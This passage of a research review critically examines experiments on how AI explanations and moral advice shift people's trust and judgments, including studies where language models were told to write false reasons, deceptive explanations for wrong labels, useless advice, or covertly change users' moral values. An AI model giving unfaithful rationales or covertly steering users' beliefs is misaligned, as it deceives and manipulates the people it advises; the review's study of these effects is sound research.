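Lakkaraju and Bastani compared several explanations of one biased model. *Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024) compared an AI's ordinary explanations with deliberately false ones. The experiments in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) and *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) compared explanations for right answers with explanations for wrong ones. *Explaining the Unexplainable* (Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues, 2024) compared giving explanations of random predictions with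 giving no explanation.

| Experiment | Participants | What differed | Did faithfulness vary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakkaraju and Bastani | 41 law students | Features named in explanations of the same model | Yes, together with the content |
| Sharma and colleagues | 99 people | Whether the AI had instructions to give false reasons | Perhaps, but nobody verified it |
| Danry and colleagues | 589 people | Whether the AI's label was right, and whether it came with an explanation | No |
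| Fan and colleagues | 205 people | Whether the AI's answer was right | No |
| Sadeghi and colleagues | 162 people | Whether a random prediction came with an explanation | No, every explanation was unfaithful |

Only two of the five tried to vary faithfulness, and only Lakkaraju and Bastani could be sure that they had, because they built the model themselves. Nobody can directly observe how a language model reaches a decision. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 thesis, notes that researchers therefore measure faithfulness indirectly, and that their conclusions can differ between tasks and models. Experimenters have no certain way to get either a faithful or an unfaithful rationale from a language model to show people.

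### Explanations that left out race and gender

Lakkaraju and Bastani studied bail decisions, in which an American judge either releases a defendant or keeps him in jail until trial. They showed 47 law students 37 facts about defendants and asked which ones a model should use. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model from a short list of if-then rules that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students most wanted.

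The researchers also generated three explanations of this model, each written as a list of rules. All three agreed with the model on 97 to 99 percent of test cases, so none was clearly a worse summary of its decisions. Of the 47 students, 41 took part in the trust test. Each saw either the model's actual rules or one of the explanations, with a warning that explanations were correlational, not causal, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

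| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | Included | Left out | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four features | Included | Included | 10% |
| Explanation with none of the four | Left out | Left out | 70% |
| Explanation with only the welcome features | Left out | Included | 88% |

The paper's claim that misleading explanations raised trust by a factor of 9.8 comes from comparing the 88 percent with the 9.1 percent. These percentages fit 8 of 9 students and 1 of 11, which give a ratio of 9.8. If one more of the 11 students had trusted the model, the ratio would have been 4.9. Chance is very unlikely to explain so large a gap, even with such small groups, but 9.8 is a poor estimate of its size.

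The students reacted to which features an explanation named and could not detect whether it was faithful. Their written comments also centred on whether race and gender appeared. The explanation with all four features was unfaithful too, because it included two facts that the model ignored, but most students rejected the model because the explanation mentioned race and gender. If a fair model had come with the explanation that named only the welcome features, the students would have had the same reason to trust it as they had to trust this one.

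The remaining six students could explore several explanations of the model with a tool that can show, for example, how the model treats defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. This fits the idea that comparing groups of cases can reveal what a single explanation leaves out, but six people are too few to show how well such comparisons work.

### False reasons seen alone and side by side

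Sharma and colleagues asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters choosing headlines with an AI's help. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 suggested headlines in 11 styles. Some came without reasons, some with reasons before or after the headline, and some with reasons the model had been told to make false. The participants first rated each response by itself and then ranked groups of responses by how much they trusted them.

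When people rated responses one at a time, style made no significant difference to trust, which averaged close to 4 out of 5. Palod and colleagues summarise this as people finding unfaithful explanations just as trustworthy as genuine ones. That is a little too strong, because finding no significant difference does not prove there is none, especially when most ratings are near the top of the scale. When people ranked the responses, they put the false explanations below the ordinary ones, and the difference was far larger than chance would produce.

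When participants ranked the explanations side by side, they learned nothing new about how the AI had chosen its headline. They could only compare the texts, so they must have ranked the false explanations lower because the reasons read worse. A model told to give a false reason may well give a weak or irrelevant one, and participants did say that irrelevant information lowered their trust. A false explanation with better reasons might have ranked as high as the ordinary ones, so the rankings don't show that side-by-side comparison exposes unfaithful explanations.

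The ordinary explanations may not have been faithful either. Sharma and colleagues assumed they were and list this as a key limitation. If the assumption is wrong, people were ranking two kinds of unfaithful explanation, one more plausible than the other.

### Explanations for wrong answers

In the experiment by Danry and colleagues, 589 Americans each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), before and after an AI labelled each one true or false. About half of the labels were wrong. Some participants saw only the label, and the others also saw an explanation that GPT-3 wrote by completing "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because". One false headline said that Planned Parenthood, an American organisation that provides abortions, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation supported it with details of a nationwide bus tour.

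A wrong label without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these effects by a further 0.32 and 0.72 points, respectively. Explanations therefore made the AI's errors more persuasive, as they had for lay people judging moles. People who said they knew more about a topic were, if anything, more likely to believe a false headline when it came with a deceptive explanation.

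Deceptive explanations also moved people's ratings further than honest ones, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues suggest that deceptive explanations may share the novelty and emotional pull of fake news. A simpler possibility is that ratings had more room to move in the deceptive direction. Someone who rates a true headline 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but down by three after a deceptive one.

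Readers seemed to notice some bad arguments, but the evidence comes only from false headlines that the AI called true. For those headlines, logically invalid explanations, which could be true without supporting the label, left belief 0.35 points lower than valid ones did. For true headlines that the AI called false, validity made no significant difference, though invalid explanations were estimated to be slightly more persuasive.

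The study's preprint, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (2024), gives a sample of 1,192 because it also counts about 600 people who rated trivia statements. At least one trivia example is wrong. It treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and labels the correct explanation, that the box is bright orange, as deceptive. The published headline results do not depend on the trivia statements.

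The honest explanations were no more faithful than the deceptive ones. GPT-3 received the label before writing either kind, so its reasons could not have produced the label. The experiment compared true and false claims about the world, so it provides no evidence about whether readers can recognise an accurate account of the AI's decision.

The same is true of the experiment by Fan and colleagues. They gave Llama 3.3 70B exam questions from many subjects, each with a right or wrong answer, and had it write a few sentences supporting that answer. They varied the style of the explanations and removed those that an AI judge rated least trustworthy. Each of 205 people saw 10 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and rated their trust in each from 1 to 7.

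| Group of ratings | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.38 | 4.75 |
| People who said they relied on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| People who said they relied on their own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
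| Politics and history | 3.82 | 4.92 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that people trusted the two kinds of explanation almost equally. Their best evidence is that ratings differed by only 0.06 points when people said they had relied on the explanation, which they did about 65 percent of the time. But people said this after seeing the answer. Someone who recognised a mistake would probably have credited their own knowledge instead, which would have removed that rating from the comparison. Across all ratings, the gap was 0.37 points, which is still small on a seven-point scale.

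The results also varied by difficulty and subject. People trusted wrong answers much less than right ones on easy questions and in mathematics, politics and law. On hard questions, and in medicine and business, they trusted wrong answers slightly more. This broadly fits the idea that readers need to be able to check the stated reasons. However, the experiment cannot show how much the explanations contributed, because every answer came with one.

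### Explanations for random predictions

Sadeghi and colleagues made every explanation in their study unfaithful. They told 162 people that an AI system called SAL3 would help them predict whether a person was at high risk of a stroke, whether it would rain the next day, or whether water was safe to drink. In fact, SAL3 chose its answers at random, and the researchers selected cases so that half the answers were wrong. Each person made eight predictions, saw SAL3's answer to each, and could then change their own.

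One group saw only SAL3's answer. The other also saw an explanation based on similar cases in real data. For example, SAL3 rated a 28-year-old woman at low risk of a stroke, and the explanation was that 86 percent of people with similar values were also at low risk. The percentage was accurate, but SAL3 had not used it to make the prediction.

When people's first prediction differed from SAL3's, the odds that they switched were 2.18 times as high with an explanation. In the fitted model, a typical participant's chance of switching rose from about 37 to 56 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.04 to 4.56, so the true effect could be very small or very large. People who saw explanations were also more confident in their final predictions and said they trusted SAL3 more.

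The researchers found no significant evidence for their hypothesis that explanations would most influence people who were least sure of their first prediction. Those people usually switched even without an explanation, about 71 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent with one. Among people who were fairly confident, the share who switched rose from under a quarter without an explanation to over half with one.

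These results show that an unfaithful explanation can be more persuasive than none. No group saw a faithful explanation, so the results do not show whether one would have been even more persuasive. For some predictions, however, a faithful explanation could have been identical to the unfaithful one. A working system could have predicted the woman's stroke risk by finding similar people and taking the majority outcome, which would have made the same explanation faithful. Someone who saw only her case could not have known which system wrote it.

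## Moral advice with and without reasons

An unfaithful rationale can change people's moral judgments only if rationales affect those judgments at all. Two groups of researchers have tested this by removing the reasons from an AI's moral advice and leaving only the recommendation. Both found that a recommendation alone shifts people's judgments, and neither showed that adding reasons makes it more persuasive.

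### Contradictory advice about the trolley problem

For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT several times whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. They did this in December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, starting a new conversation each time and varying only the wording of the question. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it.

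The researchers then had each American participant read one of these ChatGPT answers before judging a trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the "switch" version, someone can divert it to a track where it will kill one person. In the "bridge" version, someone can stop it only by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into its path. In half the conditions, the researchers attributed the answer to ChatGPT, and in the other half they attributed the same text to "a moral advisor".

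The advice shifted judgments in both versions. In the bridge dilemma, when the advice was attributed to ChatGPT, 63 percent of people thought pushing was right after reading an argument for it and 25 percent did after reading an argument against it, an effect of 38 points. When the advice was attributed to the moral advisor, the figures were 72 and 17 percent, an effect of 55 points. Krügel and colleagues call the two effects almost the same. The 17-point difference between them narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.054), so naming ChatGPT may have reduced the influence of its advice without removing it.

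Eighty percent of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. Krügel and colleagues checked this by reversing the judgments of everyone who said they would have judged differently. If people knew how the advice had affected them, these corrected judgments should not have depended on which advice they had read. But the corrected judgments still leaned toward the advice, and in three of the four comparisons they did so about as much as the original judgments.

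### The same advice without the argument

All of ChatGPT's answers in that experiment came with an argument. In May 2023 the same team ran a second experiment to test whether the argument mattered, reported in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025). They reused two of ChatGPT's original answers, one for the sacrifice and one against it. Each had one sentence of clear advice and several of argument. For half the participants, they deleted the argument and kept ChatGPT's wording of the advice. The paper appeared in a journal in 2026 as *Justification optional*.

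This experiment used only the bridge version. It had eight conditions, because the advice could be for or against pushing, with or without an argument, and from ChatGPT or a moral advisor. The results cover 1,269 people.

| Source and form of the advice | Thought pushing was right when advised for it | Thought pushing was right when advised against it | Advice effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
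| ChatGPT, without argument | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| Moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral advisor, without argument | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

ChatGPT's advice had an effect of 43 points with the argument and 54 points without it. The argument made no significant difference to the judgments of people advised to push or of people advised not to, whichever source they saw.

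A non-significant result does not prove that giving reasons has no effect, but these figures limit how much the reasons could have helped. Each condition had roughly 160 people, which gives the 11-point difference for ChatGPT a 95 percent margin of error of about 14 points. The argument could therefore have done anything from reducing the advice effect by 25 points to increasing it by 3. Including the moral advisor's figures narrows the range but leaves the upper limit at about 3 points. So the experiment is reasonably good evidence that these two arguments did not add much.

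The arguments may not have been very good. The team had described ChatGPT's answers in the earlier study as well phrased but "not particularly deep". The main considerations in the bridge problem are also obvious to anyone who reads it. Five lives are more than one, and pushing the stranger would kill him, so an argument that repeats these points gives the reader little new to think about.

### Exclusions and the missing control group

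Both experiments ended with two multiple-choice questions about who had given the advice and what that advice was. The researchers had decided in advance to analyse only the people who answered both correctly. In the first experiment, that left 767 of 1,851 participants, or 41 percent. The second experiment's sample of 1,269 also includes only people who passed.

These exclusions probably make the advice look more influential than it was. People who skim or ignore the advice are less likely to be influenced by it and less likely to remember what it recommended. Removing them leaves a sample of people who paid attention.

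The exclusions can also undo the random assignment, because the questions came after the advice. In the second experiment, 681 of the people who passed had read advice to push and 588 had read advice not to. If the researchers assigned people evenly, chance would produce a split that uneven only about once in 100 experiments. The advice therefore seems to have affected who passed, so the people left in the two groups may have differed in ways that affected their judgments.

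The exclusions may also distort the comparison between advice with and without an argument, though this is less clear. Reading several sentences of argument might help inattentive people remember which side the advice took. More of them would then have passed in the groups that saw an argument, making the argument's effect look smaller than it was. Slightly more people did pass with an argument than without one (666 compared with 603), but this could be chance.

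Neither experiment had a group that received no advice, so we can't tell from the advice effect which advice changed people's minds. Earlier surveys found that most people disapprove of pushing the stranger. If about a quarter would approve without any advice, ChatGPT's advice against pushing had almost no effect, and nearly the whole effect came from its advice to push. The comparison between 70 percent with an argument and 77 percent without one would then be the only real test of whether ChatGPT's reasons made a difference.

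Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, tried to fill this gap in Japan. Of 111 people who received no advice on the two trolley problems, 50.5 percent approved of pulling the switch and 22.5 percent approved of pushing the stranger. Another 1,814 people read advice from GPT-4 or an expert on one of four decisions, including the trolley problems. The advice changed judgments about pulling the switch but had no significant effect on judgments about pushing the stranger off the bridge, where Krügel and colleagues had found their largest effects.

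Ikeda's comparison also has a weakness, because the people without advice came from an earlier survey and were not randomly assigned. Wolff (2026), in *What Should (A)I Do?*, randomly assigned 1,168 people, most of them university students in Germany, to receive no advice or advice presented as coming from either an AI or a human expert. ChatGPT wrote all the advice, which always included reasons. Across nine dilemmas, advice to keep to a moral rule made people more likely to do so, while advice to choose the best overall outcome had little effect. Pushing the stranger is a choice for the best overall outcome, so this result also fits poorly with the idea that ChatGPT can easily persuade people to choose it.

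Wolff and Ikeda never tested advice without reasons, so their results don't show how it compares with advice that includes them. The results do suggest that an advice effect of 43 or 54 points should not be expected in other countries or with other dilemmas.

The advice is also out of date. Krügel and colleagues note that ChatGPT later began to recognise the trolley problem and stopped recommending either option. Whether a user gets a verdict can depend on how the question is worded. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, found that GPT-4o often refused to answer when asked "Should I…?", but favoured the sacrifice 99 percent of the time when asked whether it was morally permissible.

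### Everyday dilemmas and the adviser's reputation

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) uses conflicts that people might really discuss with a chatbot, rather than dilemmas few will ever face, such as whether to push a stranger off a bridge. In one conflict, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then discovers that it would sell for $300 online.

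GPT-4o wrote four sentences of advice for each option. The self-interested advice was to take the higher price, because the extra $100 could pay for education or new equipment and the uncle would probably understand. The altruistic advice was to keep the promise, because doing so would build trust worth more than the money. Participants answered on a slider scored from −50 (take the higher price) to 50 (keep the promise).

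In the first study, 189 people in the UK received six dilemmas with either self-interested or altruistic advice. The advice was the same whether it was attributed to ChatGPT-4o or to Frederick Shields, an invented adviser with a PhD in philosophy. People who read self-interested advice gave answers about 13 points more self-interested than people who read altruistic advice. The adviser's name did not significantly change this effect, although people rated the philosopher as more reliable.

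A name is a weak signal of quality, so the second study gave people direct experience of good or bad advice. Each of 490 people first judged a dilemma about either the laptop or a used car. They then tried "AdviceAI", supposedly an experimental system that needed their feedback but really GPT-4o with hidden instructions. They asked it two questions of their own and saw its advice on another dilemma.

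AdviceAI gave useful answers to half the participants and was told to give the others answers that sounded useful but were useless. When one participant in the second group asked about teammates who were not doing their share, it suggested choosing an anthem for the project, daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant. After two answers, people rated the useful version at 38.0 and the useless one at −33.4, on a scale from −50 to 50. Everyone then saw their original dilemma again, with the sensible advice GPT-4o had written for the first study, and gave a second judgment.

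The published regression implies these average changes between the first judgment and the second, where a positive number means a more altruistic answer:

| AdviceAI's earlier answers | After altruistic advice | After self-interested advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | +6.2 | −17.6 | 23.8 points |
| Useless | +11.5 | −17.6 | 29.1 points |

Advice from AdviceAI had a 5-point larger effect on people when its earlier answers had been useless, such as a recommendation of interpretive dance. With a margin of error of about 10 points, that difference could easily be due to chance. But the useless answers are unlikely to have reduced the effect of the later advice by more than about 5 points, which is a small reduction given how bad they were.

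The size of these changes may not be typical of everyday dilemmas. Landes and colleagues chose the laptop and used-car dilemmas because the advice had clearly influenced people on both in the first study, whereas three of the other four dilemmas had shown no significant effect among people who thought the advice came from an AI. This choice made any influence of AdviceAI's record easier to detect, but it also selected the cases in which people were easiest to persuade.

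### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

If AdviceAI's reputation did not matter, perhaps people were responding to its reasons. The third study tested this with 663 people, who all dealt with the useful version of AdviceAI and all received self-interested advice. Only the support for the recommendation differed:

- One group read the same reasons as in the earlier studies.
- Another read a recommendation to sell the laptop for more money, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma.
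- A third group read absurd reasons, such as that laptops can become sentient and might feel undervalued at $200, or that aliens would reward a shrewd sale.

The restatement made the second text about as long as the others. This improves on the trolley experiment, in which deleting the argument also made the advice much shorter.

Landes and colleagues found no significant difference between good reasons and the restatement. These two groups averaged 25.3 on the slider before the advice and 16.9 after it. The paper also reports separate changes for the restatement and the absurd reasons, so readers can calculate the change for good reasons.

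| What came with the recommendation | Average change in judgment |
|---|---|
| Good reasons | About 10 points towards self-interest |
| Restatement of the dilemma | 7 points towards self-interest |
| Absurd reasons | 7 points towards altruism |

So good reasons shifted judgments about 3 points further than the restatement did. The published test statistics imply a margin of error of about 4 points, so the reasons could have reduced the effect slightly or added as much as 7 points, doubling it. Landes and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a gap of a quarter of a standard deviation in people's final answers, which is nearly 9 points on the slider and more than the total effect of the recommendation with the restatement. Most of the influence may therefore remain without reasons, but the study cannot rule out that they make a useful contribution. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026),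 a smaller experiment with about 40 people per group, found that reasons added a lot, 0.80 standard deviations.

The restatement can also include a reason. The laptop version ends by mentioning the chance to sell the laptop for $300, the main reason for breaking the promise. Reading this again just before answering might have pushed people towards the higher price even without a recommendation. No group read the restatement alone, so the study cannot separate its effect from that of AdviceAI's verdict.

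Another limitation is that the study tested only reasons for acting selfishly. Landes and colleagues did this because self-interested advice had produced larger changes in the second study. But in the first study, people had rated such advice only 39.2 out of 100 for quality, compared with 78.9 for altruistic advice. Reasons counted as "good" if they were relevant and coherent, so many readers may still have found them unconvincing. Reasons for keeping the promise might have added more to the advice's effect, although people who already lean towards keeping it have less room to move in that direction.

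The absurd reasons produced the clearest result. They made the recommendation about 14 points less persuasive than the restatement did, and left people more altruistic than before. The researchers had not predicted this shift away from the recommendation, and they advise caution about it. The result still shows that people read the advice and could be put off by something in it.

### Ratings that do not match persuasion

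Reasons had no clear effect on judgments in either line of research, but they did improve people's opinion of the advice. In the trolley experiment by Krügel and colleagues, participants rated the advice's plausibility from 0 to 6. The argument raised the average rating from 3.29 to 3.95 for ChatGPT's advice and from 3.12 to 3.76 for the moral advisor's. In the third study by Landes and colleagues, people rated AdviceAI as more trustworthy when it gave good reasons, and they were more likely to say that its reasons had made them rethink their answer. But they did not change their answers significantly more than people who had read the restatement.

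People's opinions of the adviser were just as poor a guide to its influence. Participants in the trolley experiment rated ChatGPT lower in moral authority than the moral advisor (2.28 compared with 2.91). In the second study by Landes and colleagues, people were much less willing to follow AdviceAI if its earlier answers had been useless, yet they followed it to about the same extent. They also trusted it less when it gave self-interested advice, even though that advice changed their judgments more than altruistic advice did. The slider probably explains part of this difference in influence, because most people started on the altruistic side and had more room to move toward the self-interested side.

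The opposite mismatch can also occur. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes an experiment in which 53 people discussed some moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to change their judgments and other scenarios with a control chatbot. They rated the two chatbots equally likable and convincing, but only the first changed their judgments. The changes were larger two weeks later. That result is surprising for such short conversations and needs testing in a larger sample, but it gives some reason to doubt Landes and colleagues' suggestion that the effects of moral advice may fade quickly.

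Perceived helpfulness did track persuasion. In another of Wolff's studies, people made a decision, received advice and then decided again, and those who found the advice helpful were more likely to change their decision. This does not establish that finding the advice helpful caused the change, because someone who has just changed their mind has a reason to call the advice helpful.

Among people who followed the advice, those who thought it came from ChatGPT found it more plausible than those who thought the same text came from a moral advisor. When the advice included an argument, the average plausibility ratings were 4.31 for ChatGPT and 3.79 for the moral advisor. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people follow the advice first and then look for a justification. On this account, people who followed a moral advisor can point to the advisor's authority, but people who followed a chatbot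 have to believe that the advice itself was good.

The evidence for this is weak. Among all participants, including those who rejected the advice, the averages were much closer, at 3.95 and 3.76. Krügel and colleagues also consider the reverse explanation, that people followed ChatGPT because they found its advice more plausible, but reject it because it would require random assignment to have failed. However, the label could change how plausible a text seems. People who expect little from a chatbot may be more impressed by a coherent paragraph when it comes from a chatbot than when it comes from an expert.

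### Why a recommendation might be enough

The two research groups explain their results differently. Krügel and colleagues suggest that a moral dilemma is unpleasant because both options are bad, and that advice offers an easy way out. On this account, people want someone else to settle the question, so it matters little who gives the advice or whether it comes with reasons. They are more cautious in the journal version than in the preprint, writing only that advice "might" offer such an escape.

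The escape account explains the bridge dilemma better than the laptop dilemma, since choosing between a promise and $100 is unlikely to cause much distress. It also fits poorly with the results for absurd advice. If people only wanted to be relieved of the decision, a recommendation that mentioned aliens should have worked nearly as well as any other. Krügel and colleagues never tested bad reasons, so their data could not show this limit.

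Landes and colleagues propose that people ask themselves whether the advice "seems good enough". The process has three steps:

1. The reader notices which option the AI recommends.
2. The reader checks the text for obvious problems, such as incoherence or a plainly false claim.
3. If nothing looks wrong, the reader moves towards the recommended option without working out whether the reasons justify it.

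They compare this to how people treat computer code or a routine email from an AI, checking only that it will not obviously go wrong, without forming a considered view on whether it will work. The account fits all three of their studies. People judge each piece of advice on its own, so an adviser's name and record have little effect. Advice passes the check whether it comes with good reasons or a bland restatement, but fails if the reasons are absurd.

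However, the researchers developed this account after seeing the results, and its central claim depends on the uncertain comparison between good reasons and the restatement. A stricter test would vary the quality of the reasons in small steps. If people only check for obvious problems, persuasion should rise sharply once the reasons become passable and then level off. If they weigh the reasons, it should keep rising as the reasons improve. The study's three conditions, one of them deliberately ridiculous, are too few to distinguish these patterns.

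Another explanation is that people supply the reasons themselves. A recommendation to sell the laptop online may prompt someone to think again about what they could do with $100. They would then change their mind for a reason AdviceAI had not stated, so stating it would make little difference. The dilemmas in both lines of research are simple enough for this to happen. One finding counts against this explanation. Advice with good reasons was not clearly more persuasive, even though people who read it were more likely to say that AdviceAI had raised considerations they had not thought of.

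The explanations have different consequences for unfaithful rationales. If people only check whether advice seems good enough, they accept an unfaithful rationale because nothing in it looks wrong. Replacing it with a faithful one would change their judgments only if they would reject the true reason, such as that the AI had picked whichever option came first. Deleting the rationale would not help much either, because the verdict would keep most of its influence. If people supply their own reasons, even a faithful rationale might have little effect, since they would be responding to considerations the AI never mentioned.

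## Whether citing a principle or a shared value makes moral advice more persuasive

AdviceAI gave practical reasons for selling the laptop online. A model can also cite a moral principle, such as harm minimisation, or a value the user already holds, such as loyalty to friends. Citing a principle might persuade people whom practical reasons would not, because it suggests that the AI is applying knowledge of ethics.

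The most direct test is *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, from a laboratory at the Russian bank Sberbank. Its design is based on Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s, in which people heard several others give the same wrong answer before giving their own.

### Scripted verdicts with and without principles

The researchers randomly assigned 165 people to four groups, and everyone judged 18 dilemmas modelled on the trolley problem. In one, a firefighter can save five children only by breaking a window and knocking someone off the ledge to his death. A control group judged the dilemmas without hearing anyone else's answers. The other three groups heard scripted answers, which went against the common view on 12 dilemmas and were socially accepted on the other six.

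Two of these groups believed that the answers came from an AI, but a researcher was playing recordings in a robotic voice. One group heard only the answer. The other also heard one or two sentences that named a principle, such as "from the perspective of harm minimization, option B preserves more lives". The last group joined a video call with six actors, who all gave the scripted answer. After hearing the AI or the actors, each participant answered aloud and then filled in a private form.

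The AI's rationales were therefore unfaithful by design. The researchers picked verdicts that people would reject and attached principles to them.

| Source of the scripted answers | Average distance from the scripted answer |
|---|---|
| AI, answer only | 1.56 |
| AI, answer with a principle | 1.23 |
| Unanimous human group | 1.12 |

The researchers interpret a lower score as more conformity. The principles brought people closer to the scripted answers by 0.80 standard deviations, a large effect. With 41 people in one group and 42 in the other, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.35 to 1.25.

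The researchers conclude that an AI citing principles influenced people about as much as the human group did. The two scores did not differ significantly, but the margin of error on the difference was about 0.3, nearly as large as the effect of adding principles, so the human group could have been considerably more influential.

In the group that heard human actors, 56 percent of spoken answers differed from what the same person wrote on the private form, compared with 2.6 percent in the group that heard an AI cite principles. People apparently went along with the actors to avoid standing out, but had no such reason to agree aloud with a machine. The researchers therefore suggest that AI reasoning may change attitudes beyond the conversation, but they did not retest anyone later.

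### What people inferred from the principles

The researchers interviewed 20 people from each of these three groups. Some who had heard principles credited the AI with real moral knowledge. "He probably has all these moral norms uploaded into him," one participant said. Another said that "the fundamental postulates are built into him" and answered yes when asked whether the AI might know more about morality than they did. The same person felt the final decision had been entirely their own.

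People who had heard only the answers were much less impressed. One called the AI "simply a soulless machine", and another thought it needed more training. The researchers offer these comments as illustrations, not as a systematic analysis, so the comments do not show how common each view was.

The recordings named principles, and listeners inferred the knowledge behind them, although nothing had been uploaded into anyone. Listeners may not have needed much of an argument either. One recording stated that, according to the principle of double effect, whether an action is permissible "depends on intent rather than outcome". Roughly, that principle allows someone to cause harm as a side effect of doing good, but not to use the harm as the means. It usually permits pulling the switch in the trolley problem and forbids pushing the stranger off the bridge. The recorded sentence doesn't apply the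 principle to the case, so it supports neither answer, but a listener would have to know the principle already to notice this.

### Problems with the experiment

The biggest problem is that no group heard a reason without a principle, such as "Option B preserves more lives" with no mention of harm minimisation. The experiment therefore shows, at most, that a verdict with a principle-citing rationale persuaded people more than a bare verdict did. The principle, the ordinary reason next to it or the extra speech could have caused the difference.

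The conformity score is also hard to interpret. The researchers define it as the distance from "predicted" answers derived from the control group, with a smaller distance meaning higher conformity. But the AI's script contradicted the control group's views, so participants who stayed close to those views were resisting the AI. Under this definition, the scores would mean that principles made the AI less persuasive. The "predicted" answers were more likely the scripted ones, which would fit the interviews, but the published definition leaves this unclear.

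The direction of the scripted answers is similarly unclear. The researchers call the answers deontological, meaning that they follow moral rules even when breaking one would save more lives. Yet the researchers conclude that the AI moved people towards utilitarian judgments, which favour the best overall outcome. The recording about preserving more lives fits that conclusion better than it fits the deontological label.

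Finally, the researchers give no conformity score for the control group, so readers cannot tell whether the bare answers moved people towards the script, away from it or not at all.

### Why reasons might matter here but not elsewhere

This result looks very different from those of Krügel and colleagues and Landes and colleagues, who found no significant benefit from adding reasons, but part of the contrast comes from the unit of measurement. Each person's conformity score averages 12 answers, which reduces random variation, so a given shift looks larger in standard deviations. The raw shift was about 0.3 points. If people used the 1-to-5 scale printed with the dilemmas, that is 8 percent of the scale's range, with a confidence interval of roughly 4 to 12 percent. In the laptop and used-car dilemmas, good reasons added about 3 percent of the slider's range and could have added as much as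 7 percent. The two estimates are compatible, although only the first is statistically significant.

If the difference is real, the strength of people's existing opinions might explain it. A bare verdict that contradicts a firm belief looks like a mistake, but citing a principle could make it look like a considered position. One participant who heard a bare verdict they disagreed with wondered whether they had misread the question, reread it and decided that their own answer was more moral. Wolff found something similar when people received advice from both an AI and a human. People mostly followed the advice when the two agreed, but when the two conflicted, they relied on the content of the advice and how helpful it seemed. Conflict with one's own opinion might also make people pay more attention to reasons.

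The bridge dilemma doesn't fit this explanation well. Most people disapprove of pushing the stranger, yet 77 percent approved after ChatGPT advised it without giving an argument. Even if the exclusions inflated that figure, a bare recommendation seems able to overcome a common moral view.

How the advice is delivered may matter more. Even without a reason, the trolley advice was a full written sentence and the laptop advice came with a summary of the dilemma, so both gave some sign that the AI had understood the question. A robotic voice that announces only its choice gives no such sign, so adding even a weak reason might make a noticeable difference.

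Repetition could add to this. Participants heard 12 objectionable verdicts in one session, and hearing so many without explanation may have convinced them that the machine was defective. AdviceAI's useless answers reduced its influence only slightly, but people had seen just two of them before they received its sensible advice.

Under these explanations, reasons help most when a bare verdict is not already persuasive. ChatGPT's bare advice had an effect of 54 points, which left limited room for an argument to add to it. The scripted AI's bare answers seem to have had much less influence, but this is a guess based on the interviews, because there was no control score. No experiment has varied opinion strength, delivery or repetition to test which matters.

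### Choosing an adviser who shares one's values

Most people are unfamiliar with principles such as double effect, but a chatbot that knows its user can appeal to that person's own values instead. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people prefer an AI adviser that shares their values, their decisions or both.

The researchers gave 121 people in the US and UK a standard questionnaire about personal values, then eight everyday dilemmas that each set two values against each other. In one, the user must choose between a friend's birthday party, which fits benevolence (care for people close to you), and preparing for a work presentation, which fits achievement. The researchers treated the option linked to a participant's higher-scoring value as the one that participant's values favoured.

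Three AI advisers then replied side by side. For someone who ranked benevolence higher, the first recommended going to the party because being there shows care for the friend. The second also recommended going, but because it would strengthen the user's reputation. The third recommended staying home because caring for a friend includes not overextending oneself. Participants chose which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision.

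| Adviser's recommendation | Value it cited | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Option favoured by the participant's values | Participant's higher-ranked value | 31% |
| Option favoured by the participant's values | The other value | 29% |
| Opposite option | Participant's higher-ranked value | 40% |

Park and colleagues conclude that people tend to prefer an adviser that shares their reasons but not their decision. They suggest that people may want to hear an alternative, as long as it rests on values they endorse.

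A simpler explanation, that participants ignored the values and just picked an adviser whose decision they liked, fits the numbers almost exactly. If they liked the value-favoured option 60 percent of the time, the two advisers recommending it would have split that share, getting about 30 percent each. The third adviser would have come first with 40 percent because it was the only one recommending the other option.

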